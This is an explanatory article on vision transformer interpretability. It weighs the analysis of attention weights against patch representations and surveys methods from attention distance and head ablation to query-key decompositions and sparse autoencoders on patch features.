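# Attention weights or patch representations: what to analyse in a vision transformer

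## The two objects of analysis, and the argument for the mixing weights

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a set of small square patches. It keeps a vector of numbers for each patch and revises those vectors layer by layer. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each patch take in information from all the others. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard version, which changes the transformer design from language processing as little as possible. With enough training images, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks, which had dominated computer vision until then.

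Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes and how. In a ViT, the two obvious objects to analyse are the attention weights and the patch representations. The attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each patch takes from every other, and the patch representations are the vectors themselves. Researchers studying convolutional networks mostly analysed vectors, since an ordinary convolutional network has no attention weights. Whether ViT researchers should do the same or analyse the weights instead depends on how the two interact inside a layer.

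### From pixels to a prediction

ViT-B/16 is a common model and a convenient example ("B" stands for the base size, 16 for the patch width in pixels). Its training images measure 224 by 224 pixels, which gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector that also has 768 numbers, which is a coincidence of this model size. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each position in the grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, so the network has to learn even which patches are neighbours from data.

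The model adds one more vector to the 196, called the class token, which belongs to no patch and starts out as the same learned vector for every image. After the last layer, a classifier takes only the final state of the class token as input. Each of the 197 vectors is called a token.

The tokens pass through 12 layers, and each layer has an attention step followed by an MLP step. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) takes one token's vector, expands it to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. It uses the same parameters for every token and has no access to the other tokens. Both steps first normalise the vector, and both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

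z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

Because of these additions, a token's vector at any depth is the sum of its first embedding and everything the layers so far have added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. They studied small language models, but vision transformers have the same structure. A patch representation is the state of the residual stream at one patch and one layer. Elhage and colleagues also believe that the stream at one position often uses part of its capacity to store information about other positions. If that is also true for images, the vector for a patch showing a dog's ear may, after a few layers, contain a good deal of information about the rest of the dog.

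### Attention as weight times content

The attention step runs 12 computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. A head multiplies every token's vector x by three of these matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and so obtains a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score for the pair. With all the queries stacked in a matrix Q and all the keys in K, the head computes

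A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where d is the length of a query, 64 in this model. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax takes each row of scores, exponentiates every entry and divides by the row's total, so the entries come out positive and sum to 1. The result, A, is the head's attention map for that image: a table of 197 by 197 attention weights in which A_ij is the share that token i takes from token j. Any token can draw on any other. Language models that write text word by word differ in this, since there a token can draw only on itself and on earlier ones.

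Next the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, which brings 64 numbers back to 768. Both operations are linear, so their order makes no difference, and one can just as well project each value first and average afterwards. Leaving out constant terms, the head's output for token i is

output_i = Σ_j A_ij u_j, with u_j = x_j W_V W_O

Each term of the sum multiplies a weight A_ij by a vector u_j, the projected value of token j. The weight is a single number that depends on both the receiving token and the source token, while u_j depends only on the source. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the choice of source "completely separable" from what the head reads there and how it writes that information.

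Multi-head attention is usually presented as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. This makes the sum over source tokens harder to notice, because the matrix appears to mix the contributions together. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, write the operation out for ViTs and show that the layer's output is still such a sum. Splitting the matrix into blocks, one per head, gives a sum over source tokens with an inner sum over heads and a constant.

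A small example has one head, three source tokens and vectors of two numbers.

| Source token | Weight | Projected value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| 2 | 0.2 | (1, 0) | (0.20, 0) |
| 3 | 0.1 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.30) |
| Sum | 1.0 | | (0.27, 0.30) |

The head adds (0.27, 0.30) to the receiving token. An attention map shows only the weights, and token 1 has the largest weight even though it contributes the least to the result. The result alone doesn't reveal the terms that produced it, since a single source with weight 1 and projected value (0.27, 0.30) would have given the same vector. If the weights changed to one third each and the contents stayed the same, the head would add roughly (0.37, 1.00) instead.

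The formula sums over tokens, but Jeanneret and colleagues point out that its terms count as contributions of local image regions only if the tokens still hold purely local information. In an ordinary ViT, the first attention step already ends that. Their own architecture, the Hindered Transformer, keeps the tokens local because patches never exchange information, and only the class token collects from them through attention. In an ordinary ViT, a weight of 0.7 in the ninth layer is a share of whatever has accumulated at that position by then.

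### The size of each object

For one image, ViT-B/16 computes 12 layers × 12 heads × 197² = 5,588,496 attention weights. Its representations, taken once per layer and including the class token, contain 12 × 197 × 768 = 1,815,552 numbers. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of tokens, while the size of the representations grows linearly, so the ratio between them changes quickly with patch size and resolution. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also used a version with 32-pixel patches and usually fine-tuned their models on 384-pixel images. The other two rows below use these settings.

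| Model and image size | Tokens | Attention weights | Numbers in the representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 224 pixels | 50 | 360,000 | 460,800 |
| ViT-B/16, 224 pixels | 197 | 5,588,496 | 1,815,552 |
| ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | 577 | 47,941,776 | 5,317,632 |

The ratio of attention weights to values in the patch representations is the number of tokens divided by the width of a head. The two objects are therefore the same size at 64 tokens, and beyond that the weights are more numerous. Large attention maps can be hard to display. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* describes an open-source toolkit with an interactive viewer for attention heads. The viewer can display 50-by-50 maps, but the maps of models with 16-pixel patches were too large for it to draw easily.

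More numbers need not mean more information, though. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) counts about 15 million entries per image in the attention maps of the larger ViT-L, but these are computed from queries and keys that total only 9.7 million numbers. Counting the queries and keys of ViT-B/16 gives 3,631,104 numbers, exactly twice the size of the representations, because each layer turns every 768-number vector into 768 numbers of queries and 768 of keys. In the last layer, only the class token's row of each map can affect the classifier, so the other 12 × 196 × 197 = 463,344 weights have no influence on the prediction.

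### What the methods for convolutional networks analysed

A convolutional layer produces a feature map, an array with a height, a width and a number of channels. At each location it holds a vector with one number per channel. The best-known methods for explaining convolutional networks all start from this array. In feature visualisation, a researcher picks a channel and adjusts an artificial image step by step until the channel responds as strongly as possible. The finished image suggests what the channel detects, such as an edge or a patch of fur. Network dissection uses photographs in which people have marked the pixels of many objects, materials and textures. It compares the area where a channel is active with each marked area and labels the channel with the concept that overlaps best. Concept vectors allow a concept to span several channels. To find the network's direction for stripes,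 for example, a researcher trains a linear classifier on a layer's activations to tell pictures with stripes from pictures without, and takes the direction that separates them.

The natural counterpart in a ViT is the grid of patch representations. Removing the class token from ViT-B/16 and putting the other 196 vectors back in their places gives a 14 by 14 by 768 array that looks like a feature map. This choice is reasonable, but the architecture does not force it. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers adapt a popular heat-map method from convolutional networks, and finds "no single equivalent object" to the feature map. An adaptation may start from the patch vectors, the attention maps, the output of the attention step or the output of the MLP, and the meaning of the heat map changes with the choice. The paper adds that putting the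 vectors back into a grid is a step for display. It does not show that the transformer itself represents the image as a grid.

In a convolutional classifier, the last feature maps line up with the prediction, so the locations on the dog are the ones that support "dog". Patch vectors in a vision transformer do not always line up this way. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) tested this by scoring each patch as if its vector were the final class token, then comparing the average score on the object with the average on the background. The object scored higher in 98.4% of images for a standard ViT-B/16 classifier, but in only 2.0% for the image encoder of the same size in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. A ViT's final classifier is normally trained on the class token alone, so training does not require the patch vectors to be readable in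 this way. The finding counts against one simple method of decoding the vectors, but it does not show that they lack the information, and it is not evidence in favour of the attention weights.

### The argument for the weights

The argument for analysing the mixing weights rests on how a transformer divides its computation. Li and colleagues state it most clearly, and the version below adds the step to interpretability.

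1. In a ViT, attention is the only operation through which information passes from one token to another. The MLP, the normalisation and the value and output projections all treat each token separately.
2. A convolution moves information across the image and transforms it in a single operation, so the movement has no separate expression anywhere in the network. A transformer uses separate factors: the attention weights for the movement, and the projections and the MLP for the transformation.
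3. A patch representation is a sum, and it does not record which tokens supplied the terms.
4. The attention weights therefore isolate something, the routing of information in a given image, that methods built to read feature vectors leave out. Anyone who wants to explain a ViT should study them.

The first premise is true by construction for the plain architecture. The class token begins as the same vector for every image, so everything it holds about a particular image by the end, which is all the classifier uses, arrived through attention weights. The premise does not hold for every variant of the ViT. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried hybrids in which a convolutional network processes the image first and mixes a good deal of information between locations before any attention is applied.

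Every transfer between tokens needs a weight, but the size of the transfer also depends on the content, as the small example showed. A weight close to zero means that little is transferred between those tokens within that head, at least for content of ordinary size, but a large weight doesn't guarantee a large transfer.

The second premise needs qualifying, because the separation it describes also occurs in some convolutional networks. In a standard 3 × 3 convolution, each location receives a sum over nine positions (itself and its eight neighbours), and each position has its own learned matrix. The matrix for "upper left" determines both that information comes from the upper left and how it is transformed. Li and colleagues have this in mind when they observe that convolutional networks widen their view of the image and extract features at the same time. But many efficient convolutional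 networks split the operation in two, first mixing neighbouring positions within each channel and then combining the channels at each position. Their mixing weights are fixed after training, so they don't show how the network handled a particular photograph, whereas a ViT computes its mixing weights afresh for every image. That difference seems to support the argument more than the separation does.

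The separation between "where" and "what" is also less clean for a whole layer than for one head. Each head has its own W_V and W_O, so a layer multiplies x_j by a weighted sum of twelve matrices to produce what token i receives from token j, with the attention weights as coefficients. Token i therefore receives a different part of j's content through the third head than through the eighth. Nine heads that each put all their weight on a different fixed position in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood would together have the form of a 3 × 3 convolution, in which each position has its own matrix. Averaging the maps of all the heads in a layer, as people often do to get a single picture, discards the information about which heads connect two tokens, and so which part of the content passes between them.

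The example with (0.27, 0.30) is enough to prove the third premise. A related point in the weights' favour is that each one has a definition, the share that one token takes from another in one head, whereas the 768 coordinates of a patch representation have no such definition. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the network's behaviour (setting normalisation aside). This would change all the coordinates but leave the attention weights exactly the same. A feature method therefore has to find meaningful directions in the vectors before it can be used to explain anything about a ViT, and finding them is a research problem of its own.

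This conclusion goes further than Li and colleagues needed. They wanted to know what a network gains from pre-training, and they tested the role of the attention maps by training new networks that received only the maps of an old one. It follows from the premises that routing is a distinct part of the computation, but not that it is the part most worth studying. The MLPs and the projections do the transforming, and the argument so far gives no reason to think that transforming matters less.

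### Queries and keys come from the representations

The most immediate objection is that the weights are not independent of the vectors. A head computes its queries and keys from the representations at the input of its layer, and written out in full the score for a pair of tokens is

score_ij = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d

Anyone who has the network's parameters and the 197 vectors at the input of a layer can compute all twelve of that layer's attention maps exactly, because the only other thing the calculation uses is the softmax. Given the parameters, the 1.8 million numbers in the representations of ViT-B/16 therefore determine all 5.6 million of its attention weights. In that sense, the fourth step of the argument is wrong if it means that the routing is absent from the representations.

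This shows less than it may seem to, because the representations are themselves a function of the pixels and no one concludes that studying them is pointless. An analyst who follows the methods for convolutional networks inspects the feature vector of one patch without the other patches or W_Q and W_K, and so does not learn where its contents came from. Elhage and colleagues offer a thought experiment that separates the two questions. A network is run once and its attention patterns are stored, then it is run again with the stored patterns in place of newly computed ones. In their attention-only models, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. A ViT would not become linear, because it has MLPs, but the substitution still works because the rest of the layer can use any table of attention weights, whatever its source.

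The objection is stronger against the idea that one could explain a ViT from the weights alone. Suppose a map shows that a patch on a car's wheel draws heavily on a patch of the door. The map doesn't show why. The reason lies in the score. If each vector is a sum of features, meaning directions that stand for recognisable properties, the score splits into one term for every pair of features, one from the receiving token and one from the source. The largest term might pair "wheel" with "painted metal", or it might pair two features that only encode position, which would be a quite different explanation of the same weight. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses this approach to explain attention patterns in language models. The approach needs a way to find the features, such as a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation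 as a few active features out of a large dictionary.

Patch representations also depend on attention weights. The attention weights of the first eight layers partly determine the vectors that enter the ninth, and Elhage and colleagues describe how heads in one layer change the queries and keys of the next, and therefore its attention patterns. Only the first layer's inputs are independent of attention weights. In that layer, the class token has the same query for every image, so its row of each head's attention map varies only with the patch keys, which depend only on each patch's pixels and position.

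## Reading the attention maps of each head

The 5.6 million attention weights for a single image are too many to study one by one, so most research on them has looked for good ways to summarise them.

### Attention distance

The oldest summary for ViTs reduces a head to a single number. Dosovitskiy and colleagues call it attention distance. For a patch i, it is the average distance to all patches, with the attention weights as the weights of the average:

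distance_i = Σ_j A_ij × (pixels between patch i and patch j)

Suppose a patch gives a weight of 0.5 to itself, 0.3 to a neighbour 16 pixels away and 0.2 to a patch 112 pixels away, half the width of the image. Its attention distance is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 112 = 27.2 pixels. A head that spread its weight evenly over the 14 by 14 grid would have an average attention distance of about 116 pixels.

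Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed the measure on 128 images for a model with 16 heads per layer. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to much of the image and others only to a small region at or near the patch itself. The distance grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely. Short-range attention was less pronounced in the hybrids with a convolutional front end. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the short-range heads may do a similar job to early convolutional layers.

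Attention distance is loosely comparable to the receptive field of a convolutional network, which is the area of the image that can influence one unit. A receptive field follows from the design of the network, while attention distance depends on the image and on training. Attention distance also measures the distance between positions within a single layer, and by the later layers the representation at a nearby patch may hold information from distant parts of the image.

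Different attention patterns can also have the same average distance. A patch that gives about 0.76 of its attention to itself and 0.24 to a patch 112 pixels away scores 27.2 as well, with no weight on its neighbour. A high score is just as ambiguous, because a head that attends to one distant object and a head that averages over the whole image can both have one.

### Ranking heads by removing them

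Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, built an interactive tool to find out which heads matter and what their maps look like. They used it to examine four pre-trained ViTs, mainly one with 12 layers of 12 heads and a 14 by 14 grid of patches. Their 1,000 images came from 20 ImageNet classes, the ten the model predicted best and the ten it predicted worst.

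To rank the heads, they set all the attention weights of one head to zero and measured the effect in four ways. The first two measures are the drop in the model's final probability for the correct class and the change in its final distribution over all classes. The other two compare the direction of the attention step's output in the same layer before and after the removal, once for the class token and once averaged over the patches.

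The two kinds of measure can give different results. One head in the second layer makes every patch attend to the patch above it. Removing it changed the patch vectors considerably on almost every image but barely changed the prediction. Li, Wang and colleagues explain this by a head in the third layer that does much the same thing and can compensate for the loss. They removed heads only one at a time, so the ranking can miss a head that has a backup. One of the experts who tried the tool at first concluded that only three heads mattered for a picture of a macaw, which Li, Wang and colleagues call misleading.

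Two heads in the first layer stood out on the measures of the final output. In one of them, every patch attends strongly to itself. Without this head, "macaw" fell out of the model's top five guesses for that picture. The researchers find it reasonable that such a head matters early on, when the network should not overlook any detail. But the residual stream already preserves each patch's content, and this head moves almost nothing between tokens. It instead transforms each patch using the head's value and output matrices.

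Li, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the second head's map separately and traced the head's importance to the weight that the class token gives to itself. The class token starts out identical for every image, so the head adds some multiple of a fixed vector to it, and later layers may have come to depend on that addition.

So the heads at the top of this ranking are there largely because of something other than how they route information across the image. The method can't separate routing from content, because setting a weight to zero removes both. To study routing alone, an experimenter would have to keep the head running and change only where it draws information from.

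The examples from the last layer make a better case for reading the maps. One photograph showed an overskirt, which the model mistook for a fence. In one head, the class token attended strongly to a fence in the background, and removing that head raised the probability of the correct class. In another photograph, the model recognised sunglasses but also gave a high probability to "jersey". Removing a head that drew on the face lowered the probability of sunglasses, while removing one that drew on the jersey raised it. The class token goes almost directly from this layer to the classifier, so there is little room for later steps to compensate for a removed head. These are hand-picked single images, though, and the maps were convincing only when combined with the results of removing the heads.

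### A catalogue of patterns

Li, Wang and colleagues also sorted the maps by their shape. They first took the patch-to-patch part of each map, a 196 by 196 table of weights, and used a standard method that plots similar items close together. This failed to separate maps that looked different. They then reduced each map to ones and zeros, for example by setting the largest 1% of the weights to one and the rest to zero, and used the results to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. The maps formed clear clusters when plotted by their codes.

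By inspecting these, the researchers arrived at 13 patterns, which they describe as combinations of four basic ones.

| Basic pattern | Which patches attend to which | Depends on the image content | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Each patch to itself or to patches at a fixed offset | No | Lower layers |
| Horizontal | Each patch to several others in its own row | No | Lower layers |
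| Vertical | Many patches to the same few patches | Yes | Higher layers |
| Block | Patches within a region to one another | Yes | Higher layers |

In one head of the main model's second layer, each patch attends to its right neighbour, and in three others it attends to its lower, left and upper neighbours. Training thus produced some of the fixed-offset heads that could together imitate a convolution. In a head where patches attend to the one below, those in the bottom row attend to the class token instead.

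The vertical pattern often marks patches that matter for the class, such as a cat's face, but it can also come from an attention sink, a token that attracts weight from everywhere without holding anything of interest. Li, Wang and colleagues also computed a distance profile for each head, which is the average weight that patches give to themselves, to the ring of patches around them, to the next ring and so on. These profiles were nearly flat in the higher layers, and the vertical pattern helps to explain why. If all patches attend to the cat's face, some do so from nearby and others from across the image, so the average over patches is flat even though the head is selecting particular patches.

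The paper calls its list of patterns exhaustive, which seems too strong. A cutoff of 1% leaves 384 of 38,416 weights, about two per patch, so the autoencoder never receives the weaker connections. A head that spreads its weight almost evenly also ends up with 384 ones, and their positions may depend on tiny differences between weights.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, take the same idea much further, but they study StarCoder2, a family of language models for program code, and use a vision transformer only as a tool. They treat each attention map as a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, hide half of it and train the vision transformer to fill in the rest. This model, called a masked autoencoder, learned from 72 million maps. It worked only after they put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale, because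 a few tokens receive most of the attention.

Katzy and colleagues then clustered each head's maps and used the clusters to classify the language model's next predictions as correct or incorrect. Half of the predictions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Their classifier reached between 55% and 70% on most tasks and slightly more on the best one. Switching off a few of the heads the classifier relied on produced a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions out of 2,000, but switching off several hundred eliminated all the correct predictions. The maps clearly carry some information about whether the model's prediction is correct, but not much on many tasks.

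The study also points to a practical advantage of attention weights, which is that maps from different models have the same size when the inputs have the same number of tokens. Autoencoders trained on one StarCoder2 model could reconstruct maps from the others with a moderately higher error. Representations differ in size between these models because wider models have longer vectors. ViT-B/16 and the wider ViT-L/16 likewise both have maps of 197 by 197, but their vectors differ in length. The study did not test whether its other findings carry over to images, and Katzy and colleagues say that their method finds patterns but does not explain them.

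### Objects and their surroundings

Attention became a popular way to study ViTs through maps from DINO, a group of models that learn without labels. DINO trains by self-distillation, in which one copy of the network learns to match the output of another copy on different views of the same image. The weights in the class token's row of a DINO attention map, laid over the photograph, often outline the main object, although training included no information about where the object was. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) describes how later researchers combined such maps to segment images, and how highlighting objects came to be seen as a desirable property of a ViT.

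These outlines suggest that attention groups similar things together. Pan and colleagues doubted that this is true in general, because a patch may gain more from its surroundings than from similar patches. They tested 16 models from six families on 2,001 pictures, each showing a group of similar objects and one odd one out. For one patch on the odd object and one on one of the similar objects, they measured how much attention went to objects of the same kind, objects of the other kind and the background.

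In most models, attention to the same kind of object dominated in the early layers, and the share going to other objects and background grew with depth. SimMIM, a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, showed the opposite trend in its later layers until the researchers retrained it for classification. However, the measure as the paper describes it does not correct for area, so a head that spread its attention evenly would score high on background wherever the background fills most of the picture.

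### Splitting the score into pairs of directions

Pan and colleagues' second test avoids that problem because it uses no images. It starts from the matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ in the formula for the attention score. In ViT-B/16 this matrix has 768 rows and columns, but it passes through queries and keys of 64 numbers, so at most 64 independent terms are enough to write it out. The singular value decomposition finds such terms:

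W_Q W_Kᵀ = Σ_n σ_n u_n v_nᵀ

Each u_n and v_n is a direction in the space of the representations, with length 1, and σ_n is a positive number that gives the strength of the pair. All the u_n are at right angles to one another, and so are all the v_n. Put into the formula for the score, this gives

score_ij = (1/√d) Σ_n σ_n (x_i u_n)(x_j v_n)

The direction u_n applies to the attending token i, and v_n to the attended token j. The pair contributes to the score only if token i has a component along u_n and token j has one along v_n. With σ_n = 4 and components of 2 and 3, the product is 24, and dividing by √64 = 8 leaves 3. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, this pair alone multiplies token j's attention weight by e³, or about 20, relative to a token with no component along v_n. Two negative components give the same product as two positive ones of the same size, so each pair matches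 two opposite combinations.

If u_n and v_n point the same way, tokens with a certain property attend to tokens that share it, whereas if they are at right angles, the tokens attended to have an unrelated property. Pan and colleagues averaged the similarity of u_n and v_n over all pairs, giving stronger pairs more weight. The average was high in the early layers and tended to fall with depth, reaching zero in certain middle layers of some models. This agrees with the odd-one-out test.

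The exceptions were the DINO models, the pre-trained SimMIM, the very large ViTs and DeiT (which learns partly from a teacher network), where the similarity rose again in the last few layers. Pan and colleagues suspect that the training objective causes this rise. Filling in hidden patches may require patches to agree with one another, whereas classification benefits from gathering different aspects of a scene. The rise in SimMIM disappeared after training for classification, which supports their hypothesis but doesn't confirm it.

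Because the method leaves out the images, a pair can have a large σ_n even if real patches rarely have much of either component, and the average would still give it a large weight. Pan and colleagues state the assumption openly. The mathematics also requires the right angles, but the properties a network uses may not be arranged that way.

### What a map leaves out

Pan and colleagues report that many of the pairs had a recognisable meaning, such as connecting related objects, parts of one object, or foreground and background. To find these meanings, they had to go back to the representations, because an attention map gives the position of the attended patch but not the property that attracted the attention. They projected the patch vectors of real images onto u_n and v_n, coloured the patches that scored high on each, and looked at what the coloured areas showed. This is feature analysis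 much like that for convolutional networks, but with two directions at a time.

That property may be part of the patch's content or just its position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the two by splitting each patch vector into an overall average, an average deviation for its position, and a remainder, which the paper calls content. It then calculates how much each part contributes to the pairs of directions. Content-content interactions dominated, followed by content-position interactions, in both a standard ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, a successor of DINO, on 5,000 ImageNet images. Individual heads specialised in different combinations.

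The paper checks the split by showing that a linear classifier can't recover a patch's position from the content part. This is a weak check, because the subtraction gives the content the same average at every position, which leaves almost nothing that a linear classifier could use. "Content" therefore means whatever varies from image to image, and it may still encode position less directly.

Both decompositions concern queries and keys, so they explain why a head selects a source but not what information it takes from that source. For example, a head might find a car's door by matching "wheel" with "painted metal", then pass on the door's colour or its position.

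## Reading the features of each patch

One has to interpret the patch vectors to find out what a head passes on, such as the door's colour or its position. Researchers first tried this with a method that had worked well on convolutional networks.

### Images that maximise a single number

In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) adapted feature visualisation, also known as activation maximisation, to ViTs. They picked one coordinate of the patch vectors at one layer and optimised an input image to maximise the sum of that coordinate over all patches.

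1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Make eight copies. Shift each by up to 32 pixels, change its colours at random and add some noise to its pixels.
3. Run the copies through the network and add up the chosen coordinate over all patches and copies. Subtract a small penalty for total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ.
4. Compute how the result depends on each pixel, and change the image slightly in the direction that increases it.
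5. Repeat this 400 times with fresh random changes, while the added noise and the step size shrink to zero.

Without the random changes and the penalty, the search tends to end in fine, noise-like patterns that activate the network but don't resemble anything. Ghiasi and colleagues then compared each finished image with the ImageNet photographs that most activated the same coordinate, and overlaid the coordinate's value at every patch on each photograph.

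The method failed on queries, keys and values, where it produced high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. It worked on the 3,072 numbers that the MLP computes for each token by expanding its vector and applying the nonlinear function. There the images progressed from edges and textures in early layers to whole objects in deep ones, as they do in convolutional networks. One coordinate in the fifth layer produced an image that looked like gravel. The photograph that activated it most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the coordinate was active on the gravel but not the lizard.

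Ghiasi and colleagues compare such activation maps to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter for a prediction. They were surprised that the activity was so localised, since every patch can influence every other from the first layer on. The two kinds of map only look alike, though, because an activation map shows where a feature is present, not whether the prediction depends on it.

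Ghiasi and colleagues' results don't show that attention, unlike the features, is uninterpretable, because they maximised coordinates of queries and keys rather than attention weights. An image that maximises one coordinate of a query doesn't show which patches attend to which, since that also depends on the keys.

Single coordinates of queries and keys can also be expected to be meaningless, because rotating all the queries and keys of a head in the same way leaves every dot product, and therefore every attention weight, unchanged. Rotating the values also leaves the head's output unchanged if the output matrix changes to match. In the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately, so a rotation there would change the result, and individual coordinates are more likely to mean something. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest instead that the network packs more concepts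 into 768 numbers than it can keep apart, while the wider MLP layer has room for them. Both explanations may be right, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

Both also apply to the patch representations. When Ghiasi and colleagues tried the method on the inputs to the attention layers, the images were roughly meaningful in early layers but not in deeper ones. The failure is therefore evidence against reading single coordinates, whether in a query or in the residual stream. Pan and colleagues instead looked for directions in the query and key matrices, and found recognisable ones.

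### The last layer mixes the patches

In the last layer, the activity was no longer localised. A feature for shopping carts, for example, was active almost uniformly across the image. Ghiasi and colleagues investigated this with two experiments on ViT-B/16. In one, they kept the class token out of the first 11 layers, so it could collect information from the patches only once. In the other, they applied the trained classifier to the final vector of a single patch instead of that of the class token.

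| Version of the network | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.20% |
| Class token takes part only in the last layer | 78.61% |
| Classifier applied to one patch, average over positions | 75.75% |
| Classifier applied to one patch, best position | 80.16% |

They conclude that the last layer works much like average pooling and leaves all tokens with roughly identical information. Their results support only the weaker claim that most patches end up pointing to the same class. Schaffer and colleagues found that in a standard ViT-B/16 classifier, patches on the object still score higher than the background in nearly all images, so the patches are not interchangeable.

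The class token experiment is about routing. It shows that collecting information from the patches once is almost enough for classification. Looking at feature images would not have revealed this.

### Using the classifier's own directions

If single coordinates are unreliable, one needs directions that mean something, and a trained classifier already contains some. It stores one vector of 768 numbers for each class, and the score of a class is the dot product of that vector with the final class token. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the same vectors to every token at every layer. With the class vectors as the rows of a matrix E, the class scores of token i are

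p_i = E x_i

They then ranked the classes by score and measured how high the correct one came:

identifiability = 1 − (number of classes ranked above the correct one) / (number of classes)

A patch that ranks the correct class fifth out of 1,000 scores 0.996, so the average can be high even if many patches don't rank the correct class first. A stricter measure is the share of patches that do rank it first, which gives a score of exactly 1. In the last layer, this share was 60.73% for ViT-B/32, 67.04% for ViT-B/16 and 72.58% for the larger ViT-L/16. It was lowest, at 52.09%, for a model that classifies from the average of its patch vectors. That may be because only the average has to point to the right class, so individual patches can differ.

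The average identifiability rose with depth in all seven models. Vilas and colleagues tested whether patches could develop class information on their own by setting all attention weights between different patches of ViT-B/32 to zero. The share of patches whose top-ranked class was correct fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, roughly chance. Cutting the attention from patches to the class token made no difference. The first intervention deprives every layer of most of its usual input, which may by itself explain some of the drop. Still, the class information in these patch vectors clearly depends on attention.

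Vilas and colleagues also used images in which people had marked the object. The correct class ranked first for 71.91% of the patches on the object, but for only 44.70% once the researchers removed the surrounding patches. For the surrounding patches, the figure fell from 56.24% to 38.68% when the object was removed. The correct class still ranked first for more than a third of these patches without the object, presumably because the network has learned which backgrounds go with which classes.

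The same projection works on the output of each attention step and each MLP. In ViT-B/32, the MLPs raised the score of the correct class mainly in the second-to-last layers. Attention steps did so earlier, with weaker updates spread over more patches. Attention weights therefore leave out at least part of how the network arrives at a class, because MLPs have no attention weights.

A common alternative is a linear probe, a new classifier trained on the vectors of one layer. Vilas and colleagues trained probes for every position and layer. In some layers the probes recognised the class more accurately than the projection did, but their scores were poor at predicting which patches the network's decision depended on. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. The projection avoids part of this problem by using the directions of the network's own classifier. However, it therefore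 requires a model with a classifier, and it only has directions for the classes, with none for gravel itself or the left edge of a wheel.

### Sparse autoencoders on patch vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds its own directions. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs on patch vectors from the 11th of 12 layers. The encoder turns a patch vector x of 768 numbers into 24,576 feature values, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

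f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of patch vectors, and the decoder adds up these columns in the proportions given by f. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_k f_k

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the features, so the SAE learns to describe each patch with few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. After every update, Stevens and colleagues rescaled the columns of W_dec to length 1. Otherwise, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the columns to compensate. They trained the SAE on 100 million patch vectors from ImageNet and chose λ by inspecting the resulting features, so the choice depends on human judgement about what counts as a good feature.

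One of their examples uses a photograph of a blue jay. A classifier for 200 bird species, trained on CLIP's class token, identified the bird correctly. The researchers selected the patches on its wing, added up each feature's values over these patches and took the features with the highest totals. For each of these features, they retrieved the ImageNet images that activated it most. One feature responded to blue feathers across many images, which suggested that the classifier relied on the plumage.

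To test this, they lowered the feature's value and ran the rest of the network. They also added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors would not disturb the result. With d_k for the feature's column in W_dec, the whole procedure amounts to

x′ = x + (f′_k − f_k) d_k

Setting the feature to zero subtracts f_k d_k from the patch vector and leaves everything else in it unchanged. The prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Similarly, removing the "yellow feathers" feature changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird.

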